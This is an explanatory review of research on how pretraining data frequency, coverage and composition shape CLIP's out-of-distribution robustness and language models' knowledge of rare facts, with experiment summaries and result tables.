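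Udandarao and colleagues found that performance on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of pretraining examples of that concept grew tenfold. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points take another 9,000 examples. They conclude that CLIP's "zero-shot" successes are largely due to test concepts being present in pretraining. The table gives their classification accuracies for one network design, ViT-B-16, trained on four datasets.

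| Pretraining set | Count 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

Each row supports the frequency effect, but the columns complicate it. With at most ten counted examples of a concept, the LAION-400M model scored 52%. The CC-3M model, with at least a thousand, scored 39%. The rest of the data evidently matters a great deal, perhaps because features learned from other birds make a new bird easier to recognise. (The columns aren't a perfect comparison, since different concepts fall into each group.)

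The first column is the most useful for deciding between coverage and extrapolation. Models trained on the three smaller datasets did clearly worse on concepts with a count of zero than on those counted even a few times. Models trained on LAION-400M did about as well on both, and a larger network, ViT-L-14, did slightly better on the zero-count concepts, at 60.4% against 58.9%. If those concepts were really absent from the training data, this would be impressive extrapolation.

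Concepts with a count of zero probably weren't absent from the training data. The researchers set the tagger to avoid false matches, even though this meant missing some true ones, and left zero counts out of their main plots for that reason. Their list of the rarest concepts gives the red-necked grebe a count of zero, but it is hard to believe that 400 million captioned web images don't include one. The counts therefore can't establish that models succeed on concepts missing from their training data, or that models need to have seen a concept to succeed on it.

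Udandarao and colleagues checked whether near matches to the test images were producing the trend. They removed the 50 million most similar images from a 200-million-image version of LAION and retrained. Accuracy fell substantially, but it was still higher for common concepts than for rare ones.

Models still do worse on rare concepts, though the gap is shrinking. On *Let It Wag!*, a new test of 290 of the rarest concepts, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 version of CLIP scored 45.3%, 30 points below its ImageNet score. A larger model trained on WebLI, a private Google dataset, scored 67.3%, 16 points below its ImageNet score. Since both the network and the data changed, we can't tell whether the improvement came from more examples of rare concepts or from better use of the same number.

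Counting concepts is also only a partial test of robustness, because a large count for "robin" could include no pencil drawings of robins. The counts also partly measure vocabulary. A model can't learn that an instrument is called an ocarina from its shape alone. CC-3M's creators removed proper nouns from its captions, so a model trained on it has little chance of naming a car's make and model, even if it can distinguish that car from others.

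### Rare facts in text

Language models show a similar pattern with facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

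Documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, were a poor substitute for documents that mention both. When the two names rarely appeared together, how often either appeared alone no longer predicted accuracy, so the effect isn't just that models know more about famous people. The counts are rough, however. The researchers checked 300 documents by hand and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% had some relevant information.

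Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest matching pretraining documents, and so did language models given the right paragraph in the prompt. The questions about rare facts were therefore not inherently harder. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, its accuracy dropped most on the facts that had been common. Together, these results make a strong case that the number of times a fact appears in the pretraining data itself affects how well a model answers questions about it.

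One would also expect the finding to be strongest for facts like Dante's birthplace. Nobody can work these out from general principles, so there is almost no room for extrapolation. The finding doesn't extend to skills such as translation or arithmetic, where a model might learn a procedure from some examples and apply it to others.

Gathering text from more sources may not fill the gaps in a dataset's coverage, because different sources can be thin on the same topics. Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz facts by how often they appeared in each of five text collections, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

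Later models did better but showed the same pattern. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered only 48% of general-knowledge questions about popular subjects, and a smaller share of those about obscure ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) reports that when a subject and its answer appear together often in pretraining, a simple linear calculation on the model's internal state can more reliably derive the answer from the subject, such as Paris from France. A predictor built on this relation could estimate how often a term appeared in a different model's training data. That could be useful for closed models, whose data outsiders can't search.

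### Frequency or ease?

Common visual concepts may well be easier than rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues could compare their models with human readers, but the image studies have no such check. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example of "black", which appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Black is directly visible and looks much the same on shoes and on a horse. "Before" is rarer in captions and much harder to learn from them, because a scene before a game looks nothing like one before an exam. Someone looking only at a plot of accuracy against frequency would attribute the whole difference to frequency.

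Common concepts can also be harder to recognise. In some of Udandarao and colleagues' plots, accuracy dipped for the most common concepts, many of which have several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly". Their best evidence that frequency matters apart from ease of recognition comes from testing models trained entirely on 30 million synthetic images and captions, with a deliberately different mix of concepts. Frequency still predicted accuracy in these models, which is hard to explain if common concepts did well only because the things people photograph most are easy to recognise.

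Captions are another possible cause. A photograph of a brick wall shows a rough texture even if its caption doesn't mention it, but CLIP learns words only from captions. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that open CLIP models generally recognise the kinds of attribute that LAION-400M captions mention more often, and do worse on several that are seldom mentioned. Better captions might therefore improve accuracy without new images.

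*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tests CLIP on synthetic images of paired concepts, such as a broom next to something it usually or hardly ever appears with. It measures a pair's familiarity by how often the two concepts occur together in LAION-400M, compared with what their separate frequencies would predict. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the least familiar 5% of pairs than for the most familiar 5%. Changing only the neighbouring object should, in principle, leave the broom just as easy to recognise, so this is better evidence for an effect of the data than a comparison of common objects with rare ones. However, odd pairings might also produce odder pictures, which could explain some of the gap.

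*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), however, found that CLIP models did consistently well on images whose combinations of objects never occurred in their pretraining data. How often each object appeared in that data predicted how well the models did, and they did best when every object was common. On the strict definition of coverage, these images were outside the pretraining data, even though each object in them appeared there.

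## Retraining experiments that change one ingredient at a time

Retraining lets researchers separate causes that they can't separate by comparing finished models. They train a model, change one ingredient, train again from scratch and compare the results. If the two models differ by more than repeated runs of the same setup normally do, the change caused the difference.

Few research groups can afford to train on 400 million images even once, so most of these experiments use 15 million or fewer. Replacing one dataset with another also changes the subjects, styles and captions of the images, and much else, so a well-controlled experiment can show that the dataset matters without showing which of these differences is responsible.

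### Images or captions

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness. These were the size of the training set, the distribution its images came from, the use of captions in training, their use in testing, and the contrastive objective, which rewards a model for matching each image to its own caption rather than to other captions.

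To test the effect of captions in training, the researchers needed images with both captions and ordinary class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they created ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. The name of the image's class appears in this text for 94% of the recovered images. They could then train a CLIP model on the captions and a standard classifier on the labels, using the same images.

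The CLIP model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the classifier 48.7%, so captions were a much less efficient way to learn the classes. To compare robustness, the models need similar standard accuracy, which the classifier reaches with only part of the data:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
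| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

The caption-trained model did somewhat better on ObjectNet and, relative to its standard accuracy, slightly worse on the other three shifted tests. Neither kind of model was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

Half a million captions may be too few to improve robustness, so Fang and colleagues took the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already trained on 400 million captions, and trained a new image encoder with it on ImageNet-Captions. This raised accuracy to as much as 38.3%, but the models had no more effective robustness than before.

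They also tried the reverse, removing the captions from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP robust. They started with a model trained on the images alone using SimCLR, a contrastive method in which the model learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two had similar effective robustness. The classifier still used some language, because its labels came from the captions, but a simple word search replaced the language model.

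The wording of the captions used in testing didn't explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments, the researchers varied the class names and the words around them, even adding random words. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing random guesses into the model's answers had the same effect.

Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone produced little or no effective robustness. MAE, which isn't contrastive, did better than the contrastive methods but still much worse than CLIP. Fang and colleagues call the reason an open question. MAE's result is a small exception to the claim in their title, since its extra robustness came without any change of dataset.

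Captions can still produce a more accurate model, as Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, found by comparing CLIP with SimCLR. They matched the images, the image network and the ways of altering each picture. They then kept each model's features fixed, fitted a simple classifier to them for each of twelve other tasks, and averaged the accuracies:

| Training on YFCC images | Average accuracy |
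|---|---|
| 100,000 images, SimCLR | 55.5% |
| 100,000 images, CLIP with original captions | 34.7% |
| 100,000 images, CLIP with one machine-written caption each | 54.8% |
| 100,000 images, CLIP with five machine-written captions each | 58.8% |
| 500,000 images, SimCLR | 55.4% |
| 500,000 images, CLIP with original captions | 58.8% |

People who post photographs on Flickr rarely describe what is visible in them, so their captions are poor training data in small numbers. CLIP needed roughly 500,000 images with these captions before it overtook SimCLR, but only about 50,000 on COCO, where paid annotators wrote careful descriptions. Replacing the Flickr captions with machine-written descriptions of the pictures removed nearly all of this disadvantage. Once captions did help, giving SimCLR more images didn't close the gap with CLIP.

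Santurkar and colleagues measured accuracy on new tasks, not effective robustness, so their result is consistent with the finding about robustness. Better captions could raise standard and shifted accuracy together, leaving a model on the same line. But their result does show that the captions matter as well as the images, since rewriting the captions changed accuracy by 20 points while the images stayed the same.

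### Which images

That leaves the size of the training set and the distribution it comes from. Fang and colleagues ruled out size mainly by citing the random-subset experiments of Taori, Miller and their colleagues, and Fang's own runs agree. CLIP scored 10.8% on ImageNet and 8.6% on ImageNetV2 when trained on 30% of ImageNet-Captions, and 31.5% and 24.0% when trained on all of it. More data of the same kind moved the model along the line relating accuracy on the two test sets.

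Models trained on YFCC had consistently higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet, meaning they were more accurate under distribution shift than ImageNet models with the same accuracy on the standard test set. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution determines CLIP's robustness "almost exclusively".

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" credits CLIP's robustness to its more diverse training distribution, but the experiments didn't measure diversity or vary it separately. ImageNet-Captions and YFCC-15M both come from Flickr, but people selected their images differently. ImageNet's creators collected pictures of particular objects, whereas YFCC-15M includes almost anything with an English title or description.

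If diversity is what helps, combining different web sources should help too. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million examples each, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-image site Shutterstock. Models from all six sources fell on the same line on ImageNetV2, but no source was best on every other shift. Shutterstock did best on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Coverage seems to explain these differences, since a stock-image site probably has plenty of drawings and Reddit plenty of household objects at odd angles, though that is a guess about what the two sites contain.

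A model trained on 7.5 million examples from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had an effective robustness between those of models trained on either source alone. Changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly between the two. Using all 30 million examples, 15 million from each source, also gave an intermediate result. On ImageNet-R, where LAION was the better source, adding the YFCC examples to the full LAION set therefore made the model less robust relative to its standard accuracy.

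Coverage, meaning whether a kind of image is present in the training data at all, can't explain this, because nothing was removed and only the proportions changed. However, lower effective robustness doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy on the shifted test. The extra data may have raised accuracy on both tests, but by less on renditions than the LAION line would predict.

Nguyen and colleagues derive the same result in a simple mathematical model, related to the one about two clouds of points. In a problem with two classes, each dataset has a direction that separates them. A classifier trained on that dataset learns roughly that direction, and does better on a test whose own direction is close to it. On the probit scale, models trained on one dataset fall on a line through the point for random guessing, with this slope:

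> slope = (cos(angle to shifted test) × ρ₂) ÷ (cos(angle to standard test) × ρ₁)

Each angle is between the training data's direction and one test's direction. ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the classes stand out from noise in the standard and shifted tests. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples or the training method, because both affect the two accuracies equally on this scale and cancel out. A mixture's direction is a weighted average of its sources' directions, and its slope falls between their slopes.

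The proof covers only linear classifiers, which must use the same direction for every image. A large network could treat sketches and photographs differently, so it's a little surprising that CLIP behaved the same way. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained CLIP models also gave a result on the same line as one model trained on the mixture. Developers can use this to predict the effect of adding a data source before paying for the training.

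The experiments covered only random mixtures, and careful selection might do better. In the mathematical model, filtering the data with an already robust model improves robustness. This may help explain why LAION's creators got good results by using CLIP to discard images with poorly matching captions.

### How many images, and of what

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model before using it, and this might change which properties of the pretraining data matter. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, studied this with iWildCam, the wildlife photographs on which Miller and colleagues had found a benefit from pretraining. The training set has 129,809 pictures from automatic cameras, and the task is to identify 182 species. The standard test uses pictures from the same cameras on different days, and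 the shifted test uses pictures from other cameras. The score, macro F1, gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

Models trained only on iWildCam form one line, and models pretrained on ImageNet form a higher one. Ramanujan and colleagues changed the pretraining set, fine-tuned each new model on iWildCam and checked whether the line moved:

| Change to pretraining | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
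|---|---|
| Only 25,000 images | Lower, but well above no pretraining |
| Only 5,000 images | About the same as no pretraining |
| A quarter of the classes, four times as many images of each | Unchanged |
| 1,000 class labels merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| 1,000 class labels merged into 5 | Lower, but above no pretraining |
| A third as many kinds of thing within each class, same total | Unchanged |
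| Only objects, compared with only animals | About the same |
| Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | Much lower, but above no pretraining |

They conclude that the quantity of data mattered most. Changing the number of classes while keeping the total number of images fixed had no effect, whether the total was 60,000 or 300,000.

Pretraining on inanimate objects worked as well as pretraining on animals, which is surprising because every fine-tuned model had to identify animals. Stray animals in the object pictures probably don't explain this, since only 1.1% of the ImageNet images that experts had relabelled contained both an animal and an object. Pretraining on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, was no better than pretraining on the same number of ImageNet pictures.

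These results count against the coverage explanation, because the subject of the pretraining images hardly mattered. The varied camera angles that Miller and colleagues suggested can't explain the whole benefit, because pretraining on fractals, which have no camera angles, still helped somewhat. But the fine-tuning data included the animals, so pretraining only had to supply more general features, whereas CLIP used zero-shot has to get everything from pretraining.

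Whether the images looked like photographs did matter. With 150,000 images, those generated by Stable Diffusion worked as well as real ones. With 1.2 million, the generated images did slightly worse, perhaps because they tend to show centred objects with little clutter.

The ranking of these properties may be specific to iWildCam. The researchers also tried DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs, sketches and infographics. For most pairs of domains, pretraining on ImageNet didn't raise the line. One exception was fine-tuning on infographics and testing on sketches. In that case, merging the pretraining labels into 232 groups removed almost all of the benefit, though the same change had barely mattered on iWildCam.

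Fang and colleagues found that the size of the training set had no effect on effective robustness, while Ramanujan and colleagues found that size mattered most, but the two groups varied different things. Fang and colleagues changed the number of training images and tested the model without further training. Ramanujan and colleagues changed the amount of pretraining data and kept the fine-tuning set the same, so a larger pretraining set also meant that more of the model's training came from outside iWildCam.

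Ramanujan and colleagues also tested the zero-shot case by training CLIP on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION examples. They found that the line barely moved on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-Sketch, as in the earlier result. They suggest that a much larger difference in dataset size might still have an effect.

Fine-tuning also hid differences between pretraining sources. CLIP models pretrained on YFCC, on LAION and on OpenAI's 400 million images all fell on the same iWildCam line as models pretrained on ImageNet. This also limits the claim about quantity, because increasing the pretraining set from 5,000 images to about a million made fine-tuned models more robust, but increasing it to 400 million, with a different source and training method, didn't raise the line further.

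### The same experiment with text

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models. Several of them had also worked on the CLIP study that removed training images close to ImageNet-Sketch. They compared losses instead of accuracies. A model's loss on a text is an average penalty that grows as the model gives the actual words lower probability, so lower is better. On test questions, they counted only the loss on the correct answer. Loss can fall steadily while accuracy is still at chance, so it is useful for studying small models.

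They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For each combination of training data, network and other settings, they plotted the checkpoints' loss on one dataset against their loss on another. The points generally followed a shifted power law:

> L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the model's loss on one dataset, such as ordinary web text, and L_y is its loss on the other, such as science questions. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model of this kind could reach on the two datasets with unlimited size and training, given its pretraining data. Subtracting and adding these limits makes the power law "shifted". K sets the scale, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) sets the curvature. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line.

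Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 0.5, κ is 2, E_x is 2.5 and E_y is 3. Lowering the loss on web text from 4.5 to 3.5 lowers the loss on the questions from 5 to 3.5. Lowering the loss on web text by another point, to its limit of 2.5, lowers the loss on the questions by only 0.5, from 3.5 to 3.

Longer training moves a model along its curve. The researchers changed one setting at a time, trained new models and measured the area between the old and new curves. Changing the pretraining data gave an area of 0.22. Changing any one of the network design, model size, length of text processed at once, optimiser settings or tokenizer (which splits text into pieces) gave 0.01 or 0.02. The two network designs work very differently, since Llama is a transformer and Mamba carries a running summary forward as it processes text. The small area between their curves counts against the view that network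 design explains generalisation.

The table gives losses for models with about 420 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens (pieces of text). FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for educational value, C4 is more general web text, and The Pile combines many sources, though the version used here excludes its copyrighted material. MMLU consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

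| Training data | Network | Ordinary text, average | MMLU | HellaSwag | Five question sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |

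The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on ordinary text, but the FineWeb-Edu models do much better on the questions. Most of this advantage comes from MMLU, while the C4 models do slightly better on HellaSwag. As with the image sources, no dataset is best at everything. Educational pages may cover the material that exams test, but they might also just familiarise a model with the way exam questions are laid out.

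Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with 59 to 420 million parameters, and briefly trained one with 7 billion. They added public models with up to 20 billion, still far smaller than the largest language models in use. They think size is unlikely to change the pattern, but these experiments can't rule this out. They lacked the computing power to train every combination of data, tokenizer and network. One group of public models departed noticeably from the researchers' curves despite having the same training data and network design. The researchers suspect a difference in how those models connect their first and last layers, but left this for later work. The law also fits less well early in training, when losses are high.

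A good fit doesn't mean that a model can do the task, either. Mamba followed the curve on a set of difficult science questions without ever beating chance. So the finding that data determines how one loss relates to another doesn't show that data determines which problems a model can solve.

Comparing public models trained on The Pile with models trained on a deduplicated version comes closer to isolating a property of the data. The two groups fell on slightly different curves. Removing duplicates changes how often things appear far more than which things appear, so proportions seem to matter for text, as they did for the image mixtures. The larger differences between datasets could come from their content, selection, wording or a combination of these. The retraining experiments are strong evidence that data matters more than the other ingredients they varied, but they don't show which property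 of the data matters. Separating coverage from extrapolation requires deliberately removing training inputs that resemble the test inputs.

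## Retraining experiments that remove data resembling the test

A group led from the University of Tübingen has twice retrained CLIP after removing training images that resemble the test images. In 2023 they removed only the individual images closest to the test images, and CLIP lost little accuracy. In the follow-up they trained it only on natural images, which are mostly photographs, and it lost much more.

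### Measuring resemblance

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) measured how alike two pictures are using an existing CLIP model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Identical pictures score 1, and less similar pictures score lower. The score reflects both content and style, so a pencil drawing of a robin should score higher with another pencil drawing of a robin than with a photograph of a robin or a drawing of a teapot. A test image's nearest neighbour is the training image that scores highest with it.

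CLIP did better on test images that closely resembled an image in its training data. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity score of about 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data. The coverage explanation predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because typical-looking sketches are both more common on the web and easier to recognise.

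To separate the two, the researchers deleted images and retrained. They first removed near duplicates within LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images and barely changed accuracy. Then they deleted another 50, 100 or 150 million, choosing the images nearest to a test set, those farthest from it, or a random sample. Accuracy fell much faster when they deleted the nearest images than when they deleted random ones, and it fell comparatively little when they deleted the farthest.

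Half of the 200 million images seem to have contributed almost nothing to performance on six ImageNet-style tests. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to the tests averaged 50.7% on them, the same as a model trained on all 200 million. A model trained on 100 million images chosen by a deduplication method that did not use the tests averaged 43.7%.

The researchers tested whether the images nearest to the ImageNet tests were just better training data in general, with sharper pictures or more accurate captions. They measured accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits and on photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like ImageNet. Deleting the nearest images raised accuracy on digits in several cases, so those images weren't simply the best ones in the dataset.

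### Making LAION as distant from the test as ImageNet

These deletions removed up to three quarters of the data, which is too much to isolate the effect of close matches. For their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used ImageNet to decide how close was too close:

1. Add ImageNet's training images to the 200 million from LAION, with captions such as "a photo of a robin".
2. Take one test sketch and find its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set. Suppose the score is 0.6.
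3. Delete every LAION image that scores above 0.6 with that sketch.
4. Repeat for all 50,889 test sketches, each with its own cut-off, then train CLIP from scratch on what remains.

Before the pruning, 98% of the test sketches had a closer neighbour in LAION-400M than in ImageNet, compared with only 17% of ImageNet's standard test photographs. Afterwards, no sketch did. The procedure removed 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch, an average of 164 per test sketch. The researchers repeated it for other tests and for six tests at once:

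| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION plus ImageNet | None | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Pruned for ImageNet's standard test | 0.4 million | 68.62% | 49.58% | 72.74% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Pruned for all six tests | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

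Removing training images that resembled ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on it by 5.4 points. Removing those that resembled the standard photographs changed sketch accuracy by only 0.6 points, which suggests that the 5.4-point drop was more than chance variation between training runs.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP on data no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training set is. CLIP lost only about 15% of its 36-point lead over ImageNet-trained models. If close matches explained the whole lead, CLIP's accuracy would have fallen to roughly 14%, as the trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts. The researchers concluded that similarity between training and test images contributes to CLIP's performance but isn't enough to explain it.

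However, the pruning matched the two training sets only on how close the nearest neighbour of each test image was, and one set can still have many more near neighbours than the other. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images that came within 10% of the cut-off for at least one test sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected these images to strongly influence CLIP's performance. A defender of the coverage explanation could therefore reply that millions of close matches remained after the closest ones were removed.

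The similarity score also ignores captions. CLIP learns almost nothing about the word "robin" from a training image captioned "IMG_2041", even if the image nearly matches a test photo of a robin. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined CLIP models after fine-tuning and found that the similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how closely the model matched the image to its label before fine-tuning. Accuracy ranged from almost zero for the worst-matched images to almost perfect for the best-matched ones.

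This explains less than it may seem to, because a model that already matches a picture to its label is close to classifying it correctly. Teterwak and colleagues make no claim about where the match came from. But their result is a good reason not to treat a similar image in the pretraining data as proof that the model learned from it.

### Copies of the test and examples of its style

Suppose a test includes a pencil drawing of a robin. A scan of that drawing in the training set is *sample contamination*, while pencil drawings of other subjects, such as gulls and teapots, are *domain contamination*. Without the scan, the model can't have memorised the answer, but if the other drawings remain, naming the robin correctly doesn't show that the model can handle a style missing from its training.

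The 2023 pruning removed the copies and many other close matches, but it wasn't meant to remove every sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote that doing so would need a nearly perfect domain classifier, and that they weren't claiming to measure performance on an unseen domain.

### Removing the whole domain

The researchers built that classifier for the follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, judging mostly by texture. Pictures that preserve fine texture counted as natural, while those with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches and cartoons, counted as renditions. They left borderline images, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, out of both groups by labelling them ambiguous.

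They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images and set them strictly enough that 98% of the images they accepted in a validation sample were correct. At that setting, the classifier for natural images found only 41% of them, but the full set of 200 million images was large enough that the researchers could discard the rest. The resulting datasets were LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The other 64% of the images went into neither.

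The test sets needed cleaning too. Among 1,000 hand-labelled images from ImageNet-R, which is supposed to contain only renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. A model could therefore raise its ImageNet-R score by recognising ordinary photographs.

The classifiers also found many renditions that the 2023 pruning had left behind. Even the set pruned for all six tests was at least 6.4% renditions, or 11 to 12 million images, compared with about 16 million in the unpruned LAION set. The pruning had therefore removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions, leaving around two thousand times as many as the classifiers found in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's 44% score on sketches after this pruning is impressive, but it isn't evidence that CLIP can recognise sketches without training on any.

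To test that, the researchers trained CLIP on LAION-Natural alone and compared it with models trained on sets of the same size. In two of these sets, they swapped 13 or 16 million natural images for renditions. A third was a random sample of the deduplicated LAION images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training data, 57 million images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
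|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million swapped for renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million swapped for renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Swapping 13 million renditions into the training set more than doubled accuracy on renditions and reduced accuracy on natural images by less than one point. This comparison is much better than the one with the random sample, which also contains many ambiguous images. Here both training sets are the same size and exclude ambiguous images, so they differ mainly in whether they include renditions.

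The researchers didn't control which objects appeared in the two kinds of image. LAION-Rendition may contain more images of some tested objects than LAION-Natural, so part of the gain could come from learning about those objects rather than about drawing. This probably isn't the main cause, because it should also have raised accuracy on photographs of similar objects.

The random sample did almost as well on renditions as the set with 13 million renditions, though the classifiers estimated that it contained only about 4.5 to 8 million. Going from 13 to 16 million added little more than one point. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the first few million renditions, though the ambiguous images in the random sample may also have contributed.

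The researchers also repeated the comparison with the random sample using training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, models trained only on natural images scored about 40% as high on most cleaned rendition tests as models trained on the random samples. On natural tests, they did as well or slightly better. Adding more natural images improved accuracy on renditions but didn't close the gap.

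On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the effective robustness of the CLIP model trained only on natural images was much closer to that of ImageNet-trained models than other CLIP models' was. This adds detail to Fang and colleagues' finding that the training distribution drives CLIP's robustness. For sketches and other renditions, it matters most that the distribution includes renditions.

### Is CLIP's generalisation an illusion?

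*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* concludes that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. This fairly describes the usual benchmark results, since LAION contains millions of renditions.

The word is too strong as a description of what CLIP learns. When trained without renditions, CLIP still averaged 17.81% on the cleaned tests, which is 44% of its score when trained with 13 million renditions. Random guessing would score less than 1%, so CLIP must have learned something transferable from photographs.

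Some of the remaining accuracy may still come from coverage. The labelling rules count a photograph of a shoe with a well-known logo, or of a sign with a walking figure, as natural, so LAION-Natural contains some simple drawings inside photographs. The classifier also makes mistakes. Even if only 2% of the images it accepted were wrong, that would be more than a million images, some of which could be renditions. These could matter, since the first few million renditions seem to help most. The 17.81% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what this model could do using photographs alone.

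In another experiment that gives evidence of transfer, the researchers kept the number of natural images fixed and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A simple coverage account, in which each rendition helps only with similar renditions, doesn't predict this. The natural images must have taught the models something they could also use on drawings, such as the shape of a robin.

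A small number of renditions still improved accuracy on renditions more than a far larger number of extra photographs did. Renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, with quickly diminishing returns. The obvious approach for a developer who expects both kinds of picture is to include some of each, but the paper is inconsistent about the best ratio. The main text recommends one to three natural images per rendition, while a figure caption gives one to three renditions per natural image. An even split falls within both ranges.

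On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which consist mostly of natural images, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION with renditions. Renditions therefore don't explain CLIP's robustness on those tests. Photographs in LAION taken from odd angles or in strange settings might, but the researchers didn't remove them, so the experiment can't show whether that robustness comes from similar training images or from extrapolation.

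### Other domains and other models

All of these results come from one pair of domains, natural images and renditions, and one fairly small image network, ViT-B/32. The training sets had at most 57 million images, while OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million. The researchers argue that their conclusion should extend to larger models and datasets, since the gap stayed stable as they added data and earlier work found that network design has little effect on effective robustness. That is plausible, but the gap could still narrow at several billion images.

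Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested more domains. They used DomainNet, which has the same 345 kinds of object in several styles, and held out one style at a time. They tested the models on 15 kinds of object, including penguins, pizzas and saxophones, and each model had to choose among all 345 names. Every model trained on photographs of the tested objects. The last column of the table shows models that also trained on these objects in the test style.

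| Test style | Almost only photographs | Photographs and the other styles | Test style included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
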